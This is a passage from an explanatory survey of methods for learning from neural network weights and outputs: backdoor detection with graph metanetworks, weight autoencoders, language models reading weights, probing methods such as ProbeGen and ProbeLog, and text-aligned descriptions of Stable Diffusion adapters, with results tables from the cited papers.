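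The next table gives the probability that a detector scores a backdoored model higher than a clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Attack | StatNN | Flat graph | Hierarchical graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.986 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Blended | 0.999 | 0.454 | 0.999 |
| WaNet | 0.997 | 0.553 | 1.000 |

The hierarchical version in this table uses a graph transformer, which lets distant layers exchange information directly. It detected at least 99% of the backdoored models for each attack, while StatNN detected between 78% and 98%. With ordinary message passing between layers, the hierarchical method scored 0.896 on BadNets, below StatNN.

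These results are good evidence that the attacks leave traces throughout a network's weights. They don't show that the detector would find a new attack, because it was trained on examples of the attacks it had to detect. The attackers altered at least 5% of the training pictures, and altering a smaller share might leave a fainter trace. To check the fifty-output classifier this way, someone would probably have to train a collection of clean and backdoored ViT-Base models first. After a positive result, the user would still have to find the trigger. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues warn that attackers could use a published detector to design backdoors that evade it, and that a negative result does not guarantee safety.

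### Learning a code for weights

Graph metanetworks need labelled models, which are scarce. A self-supervised method first learns from the weights of unlabelled models, then uses a few labelled ones to predict a property. SANE, which Schürholt and others introduced in 2024, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code.

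*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt et al., 2025) adapts SANE to public models. The program writes each layer's weights as one long list and cuts it into tokens of 230 numbers. A transformer encoder turns each token into a code of 128 numbers, taking nearby tokens into account. A decoder reconstructs each token from its code, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. To predict a property such as accuracy, the program averages all of a model's codes and applies a linear formula fitted to labelled models.

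Mixed architectures make this harder. Layers differ widely in the size of their weights, and an error of 0.01 that hardly matters in one layer could ruin another. SANE corrected for this layer by layer, which requires every model to have matching layers. Falk and colleagues instead subtract the same mean μ from the original and the reconstruction and divide both by the same standard deviation σ, which they measure during training. The mean cancels from the error:

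(t − μ)/σ − (t̂ − μ)/σ = (t − t̂)/σ

They calculate μ and σ without padding, the zeros that fill a token when there aren't enough weights. SANE cut each neuron's weights separately, so a neuron with 27 weights left 261 zeros in a token of 288 numbers. Cutting the whole layer as one list wastes much less space. They also replace SANE's learned position labels with a fixed formula that works for models of any length.

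The autoencoder does not treat reordered copies of a model as equivalent. SANE used such copies in training, but Falk and colleagues left them out because identifying which reorderings preserve an undocumented model's function requires knowing its architecture.

### Training on Hugging Face models

Falk and colleagues searched Hugging Face for vision models tagged for image classification, segmentation, depth estimation or object detection, and found 22,055. They discarded models that had missing or damaged weights or that required running an uploader's code, and stopped when they had 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. The 2,000 training models contained 171 billion weights. Transformers made up 42% of the collection and convolutional networks 22%, while 31% had names that didn't indicate their architecture. About half appeared to have been trained on versions of ImageNet, and the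 rest came with no information about their training data.

One test of what the codes reveal used them to predict the accuracy of ResNet-18 models in an existing laboratory collection. The table shows the percentage of variation in accuracy that a linear formula explained.

| Autoencoder's training models | Tested on CIFAR10 models | Tested on CIFAR100 models | Tested on Tiny ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|
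| Laboratory models for CIFAR10 | 91.7 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| Laboratory models for CIFAR100 | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.7 |
| Hugging Face models | 69.4 | 91.6 | 90.3 |

The autoencoders trained on laboratory collections gave better predictions in every case, and also of how long a model had trained. Much of this advantage may come from training on models with the same architecture as the test models. Matching the dataset seems to matter less, since the autoencoder trained on CIFAR100 models did slightly better on CIFAR10 models than the one trained on CIFAR10 models. The Hugging Face version might still suit an archive with many architectures better because it needs only one autoencoder. But this test used only ResNet-18, so it doesn't show how well the codes describe other architectures.

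The case for public models is stronger when the goal is to generate weights. Falk and colleagues sampled new codes close to those of existing trained models and decoded them into weights for 25 architectures. After five epochs of further training on ImageNet, these networks averaged 60.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for networks trained from scratch. Networks generated by an autoencoder trained on laboratory CIFAR10 models reached only 30.7%. Some of the gain over training from scratch must come from the existing model used to choose each code, and Falk and colleagues also trained only the best of five samples.

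They also generated starting weights for GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million weights, although they had collected only vision models. GPT-2 learned faster from these weights than from the usual random ones. The codes therefore seem to capture patterns that are useful for text as well as images, though some of the vision models may have been trained alongside text. This is evidence that the method can produce useful starting weights for a new kind of data, but not that anyone could use the codes to work out what an undocumented language model does.

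### Giving weights to a language model

Researchers can use general-purpose language models to read weights without training a metanetwork. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play. The prompt named the network's inputs, such as obstacles and reward targets, which gave GPT-6 Astra a strong clue.

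Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers as plain text, rounded to three decimal places. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks, and the prompts did not name the datasets or classes.

Claude correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates in one network, because its batch normalisation layers stored running variances near 0.729. A running variance starts at 1, and with the usual settings each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of a new one, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three updates. Claude also found that the final weights of a CIFAR10 classifier separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the other six, which matches the split between vehicles and animals in the standard class order.

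Claude named CIFAR10 with 90% confidence, but it could have been relying on its memory of a famous dataset. To test this, Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which didn't change the network's features or accuracy. Claude used the weights to find the vehicles at their new positions. But it named the classes from memory, in the standard order, so it misread all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses.

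In another control, Ahmed shuffled the numbers within every array, which destroyed the network's ability to classify pictures. Claude found that the split between vehicles and animals was missing and lowered its confidence to 45%, but it still guessed CIFAR10 and didn't detect the scrambling.

Less familiar datasets produced similar mistakes. Claude said with at least 80% confidence that networks trained on Japanese characters had been trained on MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. It also mistook fast-food classifiers for CIFAR10 classifiers. One network recognised types of land in satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude said with 70% confidence that the network had been trained on animal photographs. It correctly linked a feature that responds to green with output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when the class was trees.

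Claude's explanations were not reliable evidence either. On the Japanese characters, Claude concluded that the pictures were grey because the weights for the three colour channels differed by no more than 0.385, the largest difference possible under the usual random starting weights. A grey picture is identical in all three channels, so training on grey pictures changes their weights equally and the differences never grow. But networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed under this limit.

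These are mostly single runs with one model. Claude had to do the arithmetic without a calculator, and it reported that it read the first and last layers closely but only sampled the middle ones. Ahmed did not ask it to compute a network's output for a given picture, which would have tested directly whether it could follow the calculation. A model that could write and run code might do much better. Ahmed also describes Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned to read weights with the help of code, which reportedly simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy.

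The fifty-output classifier's size is another obstacle. ViT-Base has nearly 700 times as many weights as the networks in this experiment, so even listing all its weights in a prompt would be impractical.

### Whether to build in symmetry

Researchers disagree about whether metanetworks should account for neuron order. In their Model Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues argue for avoiding the problem by using ordinary networks on tasks where order doesn't matter, such as comparing models from the same tree or looking at models' outputs. They note that equivariant metanetworks need special rules for each type of layer, and they think the existing designs take too much compute to use on millions of models.

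Han and colleagues, by contrast, say in their survey that accounting for symmetry is crucial when learning from weights. They expect equivariance to help metanetworks generalise across architectures. This would greatly help with a public repository, where a separate metanetwork for every tree would leave many models uncovered.

The measurements by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues partly support the complaint that equivariant methods need too many computing resources. Training a flat graph metanetwork with a single layer on one ViT-S/16 model took 51.8 GiB of graphics memory. The hierarchical method with lighter updates needed only 13.2 GiB. Of the three methods they compared, it was the only one that could process a network as large as ViT-Base on a single card. It read a ViT-S/16 model in 0.23 seconds. At that rate, one card could read 2.96 million models of this size in about eight days, not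 counting the time to download and load them. This weakens the complaint for a repository of small vision models.

The complaint still holds for large language models. The memory required grows in proportion to the number of weights, so training on a model with 7 billion weights would take over 4,000 GiB. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that models with billions of weights remain difficult. They also had to write separate rules for convolutions, normalisation, skip connections and attention, as Horwitz and colleagues would expect.

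The hierarchical method generalized to transformers of new shapes, but did poorly on larger ones and on descendants of an unfamiliar ancestor. The last result is the strongest evidence against the hope that equivariance will remove the need to identify a model's tree.

It is also unclear how much of the method's success comes from respecting symmetry. On ResNet-18, SANE's τ was 0.633, compared with about 0.90 for the graph methods. SANE has no built-in symmetry, but it was also trained on about a fifth as much data as in its original experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. StatNN ignores neuron order and still does worse than the graph methods.

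The two approaches have mostly been tested on different problems. The single-tree metanetworks identify training classes, whereas the graph metanetworks predict accuracy or detect backdoors. A more useful comparison would be to train both on three of Model Jungle's trees and test how well they identify the training classes of models in the fourth.

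## Passing inputs through an undocumented model

Users can avoid the problem of neuron order by running a model and recording its outputs, because networks that compute the same function give the same outputs regardless of neuron order. This also lets them compare models with different architectures, as long as the models accept the same inputs.

However, this method requires running the model, which takes working code for its architecture and inputs in the right format. The weight shapes of the fifty-output classifier show the size of its input images, but not whether the trainer scaled pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. With the wrong scaling, the model still returns fifty scores, but they may be misleading.

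Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compare the choice between reading a model's weights and passing inputs through it to the analysis of unknown software. Analysts can read a program's machine code or run the program and watch what it does, and they more often run it.

### How many inputs are enough

Two models can give the same outputs for some inputs and different outputs for others. For example, swapping the outgoing weights of the earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 5·relu(3x), changes its output for an input of 1 but not for −1, where it stays 0. A user who tested only negative inputs would not notice the change.

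*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many probes it takes to rule out any such difference. Its main result covers networks whose activation functions are analytic, a very smooth kind that includes tanh and sigmoid. If the architecture has q weights, almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes is enough to guarantee that two versions that agree on all of those probes agree on every input. For a network with 86 million weights, like ViT-Base, that means about 172 million probes.

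For ReLU networks, no finite number is enough. Three ReLU neurons can produce a narrow bump:

relu(x − a) − 2·relu(x − b) + relu(x − c)

If b is halfway between a and c, this is zero everywhere except between a and c. Such a bump can fit in a gap between any probes the user chooses. Sarangi and colleagues show that enough random probes can still make a large average difference unlikely. But a small average difference does little to rule out a backdoor, which may affect only a tiny share of possible inputs.

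Predicting a single property is much easier than identifying the whole function. The probes only have to produce different responses from models that differ in that property, and about a hundred probes can be enough.

### Learning the probes

Kahana and colleagues designed ProbeGen, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, to find such probes. It builds on a simpler method in which a metanetwork C predicts a property y of a model f from its responses to k probes:

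ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ))

Training adjusts C and the probes together but does not change the weights of the examined models. For an image classifier, the probes are synthetic images whose pixel values are learned.

Learning the probes was of little use in the simpler method. On a task involving clothing recognition, 128 learned probes gave 80.8% accuracy, while 128 random ones gave 85.6%. The learned images looked like fine-grained noise, and Kahana and colleagues suspected that the probes had overfitted to accidental features of the training models.

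ProbeGen therefore limits what the probes can look like. Each probe starts as a list of 32 learned numbers, zᵢ, and a generator G that all the probes share turns this list into an input:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

For images, G is a stack of convolutional layers, which encourages patterns among neighbouring pixels. Image generators normally have a nonlinear activation such as relu between layers so that they can produce more varied images. Kahana and colleagues removed these activations because the probes already had too much freedom. Without them, a stack of three layers can produce nothing that a single layer couldn't:

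G(z) = W₃W₂W₁z = Wz

The extra layers still affect training, because gradient descent on a product of matrices tends to favour simpler solutions. When Kahana and colleagues put the activations back, the gap between training and test performance grew and the test scores fell. Replacing the convolutions with fully connected linear layers also lowered the scores, so the local patterns helped too.

The ProbeGen experiments used four collections of small networks. In two of them, each network stores one picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its brightness. The metanetwork has to recognise the digit (MNIST) or item of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) in the picture. The other two collections contain thousands of image classifiers with three to five layers, all trained on CIFAR10, and the metanetwork has to rank the classifiers by test accuracy. In one of these collections, CIFAR10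 Wild Park, the classifiers have varied architectures.

The table gives the share of correct answers for the stored pictures and Kendall's τ for the classifiers. Neural Graphs is a graph metanetwork, and HiddenProbe is a later method by Sarangi and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10-GS | CIFAR10 Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
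| Neural Graphs with 128 probes | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 probes learned without a generator | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen with 128 probes | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.986 | 0.886 | 0.965 | 0.940 |

A model's responses to probes help most when architectures vary. On Wild Park, adding probes to Neural Graphs raised τ from 0.817 to 0.885, while ProbeGen reached 0.926 with only 16 probes and without reading any weights.

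ProbeGen also needs much less computation than Neural Graphs. For a batch of 64 networks, it took 3.41 billion arithmetic operations on CIFAR10-GS, compared with 94.56 billion for Neural Graphs. On MNIST the figures were 0.02 billion and 63.40 billion. But these networks are tiny. To learn the probes, the program must compute gradients through several whole models at once, which takes a similar amount of computation to training those models. Kahana and colleagues say this would make the method difficult to use on a model the size of Stable Diffusion.

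The accuracy predictions seem to rely partly on the classifier's confidence. More accurate classifiers gave more sharply peaked probabilities, and a metanetwork given only how spread out the probabilities were still reached a τ of 0.877. The predictions might therefore be too high for a classifier that is confident but wrong.

HiddenProbe records the values in every hidden layer as well as the output. This brings back the problem of neuron order, so its metanetwork summarises each layer in a way that ignores order. In theory, hidden values greatly reduce the number of probes needed to identify a network. A plain network with suitable smooth activations needs one more probe than the width of its widest layer. In experiments, HiddenProbe did about as well as ProbeGen, or better, with half as many probes. Sarangi and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers rather than rerunning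 the methods.

Methods like ProbeGen need each output to mean the same thing in every model, which seriously limits their use on undocumented classifiers. The CIFAR10 classifiers meet this requirement because they all have the same ten classes. On a public repository, output 31 might stand for peacocks in one model and tractors in another.

### Finding names for outputs

Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025), in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, avoid this limitation by describing each output separately. Their method, ProbeLog, sends a fixed, ordered list of n photographs through a classifier f and records the score at output i for each:

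φ(f, i) = [f(x₁)ᵢ, f(x₂)ᵢ, …, f(xₙ)ᵢ]

This list is the output's descriptor. A "dog" output should have a similar descriptor whether the classifier's other classes are cats or lions, and wherever "dog" comes in the order. The program normalises each descriptor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because some models produce larger scores than others.

To search by text, the program uses CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The program measures the similarity between the query, such as "peacock", and each of the n photographs, then normalises these similarities in the same way to form the query's descriptor.

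Suppose a classifier has two unnamed outputs, A and B, and the list contains four photographs. The raw values are invented:

| Photograph | A | B | "Peacock" | A, normalised | B, normalised | "Peacock", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock | 9 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 1.40 |
| Hen | 3 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| Tractor | 3 | 22 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 1.67 | −0.20 |
| Beach | 1 | 10 | 0.18 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −1.40 |

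For the photograph of a peacock, B's raw score is higher than A's, but B's scores are high for everything. Normalising corrects for this. The program then compares descriptors only on the k photographs that best match the query. With k = 2, these are the peacock and the hen, and the distances are

A: √((1.40 − 1.67)² + (0.20 + 0.33)²) ≈ 0.60

B: √((1.40 + 0.33)² + (0.20 + 1.00)²) ≈ 2.11

A is the closer match for "peacock".

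Kahana and colleagues compare only the best-matching photographs because they expect a model's scores to be unreliable for pictures unlike anything it learned to recognise. In one set of text searches, the top result was right 43.8% of the time with this rule, 16.9% when the program compared all the photographs and 6.3% when it compared a random selection. When the program used the best-matching photographs without normalisation, the top result was never right.

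They tested ProbeLog on two collections. INet-Hub contains 1,500 classifiers that they trained themselves, each on 15 to 200 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Together these classifiers have over 85,000 outputs. Nine in ten of the classifiers started from one of 49 pretrained models, and the rest from random weights. HF-Hub contains 71 classifiers that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, with about 400 outputs in total. The table gives the percentage of searches that found a correct output when the inputs were 4,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

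| Query | Collection searched | Top result correct | Correct output in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | INet-Hub | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Class name | HF-Hub | 34.0 | 53.7 |
| Output from INet-Hub | Rest of INet-Hub | 72.8 | 92.6 |
| Output from HF-Hub | INet-Hub | 40.6 | 58.6 |
| Output from INet-Hub | HF-Hub | 26.1 | 43.6 |

A random result from INet-Hub would be right about 0.1% of the time, because the collection has 1,000 classes.

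Someone documenting a model starts from one output and needs its name. A search by class name starts from the name instead, and it succeeds if it ranks any one of INet-Hub's roughly 85 outputs for that class first. The searches that start from a Hugging Face output are closer to documenting a model, since the nearest output in a documented collection could supply the name. On that basis, the name would be right for about two in five outputs. Kahana and colleagues also accepted "cat" as a match for "Siamese cat" and vice versa, so some of the correct names would be vague.

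The choice of input images affects the results. With ImageNet pictures instead of COCO scenes, the top result for a class name in INet-Hub was right 55.4% of the time. With synthetic images of overlapping shapes, it was right 1.0% of the time. However, images of the same kind had worked about as well as learned probes for ranking CIFAR10 classifiers by accuracy. COCO has no medical images, so it would probably work poorly for identifying the outputs of a classifier of cell samples.

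*Zero-Shot Model Search via Text-to-Logit Matching*, the 2026 journal version of the ProbeLog paper, adds a correction for outputs that come up in too many searches. The correction adjusts an output's distance from the query based on that output's distances from related concepts. The paper also reports that more accurate models tend to rank higher in the results.

### Collaborative probing

Most of ProbeLog's computation goes into running thousands of photographs through every model. To reduce it, Kahana and colleagues send each model a different random selection of the photographs and estimate the missing scores. They arrange the scores in a matrix X, with a row for each output and a column for each photograph, and look for two much smaller matrices U and V whose product UᵀV matches the scores they measured. They then use the product's remaining entries as the estimates.

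Film recommendation services use this technique to predict someone's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. It works here because outputs that respond similarly to some photographs tend to respond similarly to others.

With a list of 8,000 photographs, sending each model 320 of them (4%) and estimating its scores on the rest worked as well as sending every model the same 1,200 (15%). This method requires a large collection of models, so a user with a single undocumented model would need scores that someone else had already collected.

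### A forensic search on two public models

In *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) had already tried to identify the classes of undocumented models from Hugging Face. Their method needs only the model's top predicted class for each picture, not its scores.

For each output, the program calculates what share of the pictures in each ImageNet class the model assigns to that output. It includes shifted, rotated and slightly altered copies, because a model should give stable answers for the kind of object it learned to recognise. For the "airplane" output of a CIFAR10 classifier, the best matches were airliner (0.94), wing (0.92), warplane (0.84) and hammerhead shark (0.74).

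To remove the shark, the program uses ImageNet's hierarchy, a tree in which related classes are close together. It looks for a group of classes D that maximises

α × (share of pictures assigned to the output) + (1 − α) × (average closeness of the classes in D)

where closeness is 1 divided by the number of steps between two classes in the tree, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The result for "airplane" was a group of airliners, wings and warplanes.

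Zhang and colleagues then picked two models whose repositories had no description. One was a MobileNet with 1,000 outputs. The search matched 991 of them to single ImageNet classes, and the outputs mostly followed ImageNet's numbering. When they treated the model as an ImageNet classifier, it got 69.5% of ImageNet's test pictures right.

The test score is the strongest evidence because it depends on both the names and their order. With the names in random order, accuracy would have been about 0.1%. The reported accuracy on the training pictures is 99.5%, which is surprisingly high for such a small network. The model was an easy case, since its 1,000 outputs suggested ImageNet and the search used ImageNet pictures.

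The other model was a ResNet-50 with three outputs. The search matched all three to ImageNet's "plant" group, which contained only daisies and yellow lady's slipper orchids. Zhang and colleagues then tried a set of flowers, which had an average score of 0.36, and a set of leaves, which averaged 0.83. The best match among the leaves was *Cercis chinensis*, a tree in the bean family. They concluded that the model might classify leaves that look like bean leaves.

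The repository's name, "timm-resnet50-beans-copy", supports this but also means that the investigation wasn't blind. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the three outputs scored 0.81, 0.74 and 0.72 on the same plant pictures, and shares of the same pictures can't add up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues probably calculated the scores after discarding pictures assigned to other outputs, in which case they mainly show that the model's answers were stable.

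The search also found only what the three classes had in common. A public dataset called Beans has three classes, one for healthy leaves and two for leaf diseases. If the model was trained on it, a description that labeled all three classes "leaves" would omit the model's purpose, which is to identify leaf diseases.

When no class comes close, the program returns "not found". But a classifier gives some answer for any input, so a match can be accidental. The best match for the CIFAR10 classifier's "truck" output was "entertainment center", probably because both are boxy. An uploader can also deliberately mislead the search. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 500 extra CIFAR10 pictures for each digit, such as aeroplanes labelled 0. It still recognised 99.2% of digits, but the search matched its output for 0 to wings, airliners, warplanes and airships.

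### Running a model compared with reading its weights

When a classifier's outputs are unnamed, running the model has a clear advantage because the result applies to a particular output, whereas a single-layer metanetwork gives only an unordered list of classes. ProbeLog could match the names on that list to the outputs.

Running the model is also the better choice when its ancestor is unknown. INet-Hub mixes descendants of 49 pretrained models with networks trained from scratch, and ProbeLog works without labels for which is which, while a single-layer metanetwork works only within one tree. The advantage is less certain for predicting accuracy. ProbeGen worked across varied architectures on Wild Park, but that test doesn't show whether it would fail on descendants of an unfamiliar ancestor, as the graph metanetworks did.

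Running one model takes little time. At 100 pictures a second, 4,000 photographs take 40 seconds. Users can also choose each input based on the model's earlier responses. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which choosing inputs this way took exponentially fewer of them than using a fixed list, although the experiment involved recurrent networks, which process sequences one step at a time.

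For an index of millions of models, reading weights takes much less downloading and computation than running the models. If all 2.96 million models on Hugging Face were the size of ViT-Base, downloading one matrix from each would take about 7 terabytes, compared with about 1,000 terabytes for the complete files needed to run them. Running them would also take 950 million passes, even with collaborative probing at 320 photographs per model. Kahana and colleagues kept to small collections mainly because they didn't have the resources to run a million models.

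Once somebody has run the models, the resulting index is small. The INet-Hub models take up 400 GB, and their descriptors for 8,000 photographs only 1.4 GB. A repository could reasonably read the weights of models in large trees, where one metanetwork covers thousands of models, and run only the others.

Reading the weights looks more promising for models that generate images. ProbeLog relies on a classifier having one output per class, but an image generator outputs pixels. Kahana and colleagues note that earlier methods for searching generative models typically needed about 50,000 probes, because they had to summarise the whole range of images a model could produce. Horwitz and colleagues instead match the weights of an image-generation adapter to text, without generating any images.

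## Describing image-generation adapters in words

Image-generation adapters suit this approach because their files contain only what fine-tuning changed. For classifiers, subtracting the root's weights before probing improved accuracy on three of the four trees. Shin and colleagues point out that an adapter needs no subtraction because the product BA is already the difference from the base model.

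The metanetwork doesn't take the base model's weights as input, so one metanetwork can process adapters for slightly different versions of a base model. The adapters in Model Jungle are for four versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.2 to 1.5. One metanetwork works for all four because they come from the same Model Tree. An adapter for an unrelated image generator changes neurons that have different roles, so it needs a different metanetwork.

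An adapter also tends to have a single subject, such as a dog breed, a person or a painting style. A short phrase can therefore describe it fairly well, whereas describing a classifier requires a list of its classes.

### Different matrices with the same product

The two matrices in an adapter's file are not unique. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so an adapter that stores BR and R⁻¹A changes the base model in exactly the same way as one that stores B and A. In the simplest case, r is 1 and R is a single number. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 gives (10, 20) and (0.3, 0.4), which have the same product. Averaging the two versions of each matrix gives (5.5, 11) and (1.65, 2.2), and the product of those is about three times too large.

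At rank 16, R has 256 entries and can mix the columns of B as well as rescale them. Training programs usually fill A with random numbers at the start, so two adapters trained on the same pictures can contain quite different matrices.

One remedy is to multiply the matrices, which cancels R. Horwitz and colleagues give ProbeX the full product X = BA. For a 1,280 × 1,280 layer of Stable Diffusion at rank 16, this expands 40,960 stored numbers into about 1.6 million. If only the layer's response to a probe u is needed, computing B(Au) gives the same answer as Xu without the expansion and takes 40,960 multiplications.

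The other remedy is a metanetwork that takes B and A separately but gives the same prediction for every R. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) took this route in *Learning on LoRAs*. One way to build such a metanetwork is to multiply the outer sides of the two matrices by learned matrices P and Q before combining them:

(PB)(AQ) = P(BA)Q

R sits between B and A, so it cancels here too, and the designer can use P and Q to make the result as small as they like. Horwitz and colleagues, who developed ProbeX at about the same time, note that Putterman and colleagues' method can be seen as a kind of probing.

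### Matching weights to text

A metanetwork with one output per class can recognise only the classes in its training examples. Horwitz and colleagues instead train ProbeX to map each adapter to a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is close to the embedding of a phrase describing the adapter. In the training examples, this phrase contains the name of the adapter's training class. CLIP's text encoder computes the phrase's embedding, and phrases with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

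Shin and colleagues describe their version of the procedure in the most detail. The metanetwork turns an adapter's update into an encoding e of 512 numbers. CLIP embeds the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the name of each candidate class c, and a learned matrix converts each embedding into another 512 numbers, t_c. The score of a class is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular:

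s_c = (e · t_c) / (‖e‖ ‖t_c‖)

For an adapter whose true class is y, training reduces

−log [exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c)]

This raises the score of the correct phrase relative to all the others. CLIP itself doesn't change.

The program classifies a new adapter by picking the candidate phrase with the highest score. The user can add "peacock" to the candidates by typing it, even if no adapter in the training examples showed peacocks. The quality of the answer depends on how well the metanetwork has learned which differences in weights go with which differences in meaning. Tests on held-out classes measure this.

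### The Stable Diffusion adapters

Horwitz and colleagues trained 10,000 rank-16 adapters, each on 5 to 10 ImageNet photographs of a single class. They varied the learning rate, the number of training steps (450 to 700), the wording of the captions and the version of Stable Diffusion.

The adapters form two sets of 5,000. One has 25 adapters for each of ImageNet's first 200 classes, mostly animals, including many dog breeds. The other has five adapters for each of 1,000 classes. Horwitz and colleagues held out 30 classes from the first set and 150 from the second, leaving 170 and 850 familiar classes. With 70% of the adapters used for training, a familiar class has about 17 training examples in the 200-class set but only three or four in the 1,000-class set.

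The table shows how often, in per cent, each method named the right class. The candidates all come from the same group as the right class, either familiar or held-out.

| Method | Source | 170 familiar | 30 held-out | 850 familiar | 150 held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Linear reader | Horwitz and colleagues | 80.1 | 70.6 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| ProbeX | Horwitz and colleagues | 97.3 | 89.8 | 29.6 | 50.5 |
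| ProbeX | Heo and colleagues | 98.48 | 94.01 | 35.75 | 52.42 |
| MVProbe | Heo and colleagues | 99.80 | 95.53 | 97.88 | 97.96 |
| ProbeX, 512 probes | Shin and colleagues | 97.92 | 93.25 | 32.22 | 52.77 |
| MVProbe | Shin and colleagues | 99.80 | 95.25 | 98.00 | 97.09 |
| R-DSProbe | Shin and colleagues | 99.84 | 95.53 | 99.04 | 98.48 |

In the original experiments, ProbeX identified the right class for 89.8% of adapters when choosing among 30 held-out classes and for 50.5% among 150. On the larger set, the newer methods MVProbe and R-DSProbe reached 97.09% and 98.48% in the same group's runs. R-DSProbe's advantage over MVProbe is statistically significant on the 1,000-class set but not on the 200-class set. For adapters, R-DSProbe subtracts a learned reference that starts as the average of the training updates.

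In the 1,000-class set, ProbeX was more accurate on held-out classes (50.5%) than on familiar ones (29.6%), mainly because it chose among only 150 held-out classes but 850 familiar ones. Its accuracy was about 76 times the guessing rate on held-out classes and about 250 times on familiar ones. In the 200-class set, where ProbeX made few errors, it did worse on held-out classes despite having fewer candidates.

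It is less clear why ProbeX struggled so much with 850 classes. It had few examples per class, but so did MVProbe. One possible explanation is that MVProbe standardises its responses, which removes differences in the overall size of the updates. Those differences may be large, since the highest learning rate in the collection is about 17 times the lowest. If so, standardisation could explain much of MVProbe's advantage here, along with its extra views of the matrix.

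Removing ProbeX's relu step made little difference on familiar classes, but in the 200-class set it lowered accuracy on held-out classes from 89.8% to 56.4%. A linear metanetwork can evidently learn to tell familiar classes apart without learning a general link between weights and meaning. On the 1,000-class set, the linear reader similarly beat ProbeX on familiar classes but did worse on held-out ones.

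Shin and colleagues' held-out scores are probably somewhat optimistic. They saved versions of the metanetwork during training and used a validation set to pick one for each test. For the held-out test, the validation adapters came largely from the same held-out classes as the test adapters. In the 200-class set, all 30 held-out classes appeared in both. The metanetwork never trained on those classes, but they influenced which version was picked. Someone with an adapter of unknown subject couldn't pick a version this way.

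The user must also supply the candidate phrases. An adapter with an empty model card could depict any subject, so a realistic list would be much longer than 150 phrases and contain many near-synonyms. If the true subject isn't on the list, the program still returns the nearest phrase.

### Why text alignment works for adapters

In the preliminary experiments described earlier, aligning classifier weights with text did not extend to held-out classes. Horwitz and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion models differ because of their cross-attention layers, through which the prompt guides the image. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the cross-attention layers compute queries from the unfinished image and keys and values from the text, so fine-tuning these layers changes how the model connects words with images. Classifiers like those in Model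 Jungle have no text input and no such layers.

The results for individual layers fit this explanation but don't prove it. The ten layers that worked best on familiar classes were all in cross-attention. The best of them, a query matrix, scored 89.8% on held-out classes, 6.6 points more than the second best. Cross-attention output matrices generalised less well. One scored 94.6% on familiar classes but 66.5% on held-out ones, while a query matrix in the middle of the network scored 86.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy on familiar classes can therefore be misleading when choosing a layer for unknown subjects, so it is better to test layers on held-out classes.

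Another possible explanation is that Stable Diffusion was trained with CLIP's text encoder, so its weights already fit CLIP's embeddings. When Horwitz and colleagues replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same kind, accuracy on the 30 held-out classes was 86.0%. With BLIP2, a different kind of model, it was 56.4%. The text encoders therefore do not need to match exactly, but the choice of text model still matters a lot.

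### Finding similar adapters and detecting unfamiliar ones

Encodings can also be useful without candidate phrases. The distance between two adapters' encodings indicates how similar their subjects are, so a user with an undocumented adapter can find the closest documented ones and read their model cards. In the examples that Horwitz and colleagues show, the nearest neighbours of an adapter trained on one animal breed were trained on the same breed or similar ones.

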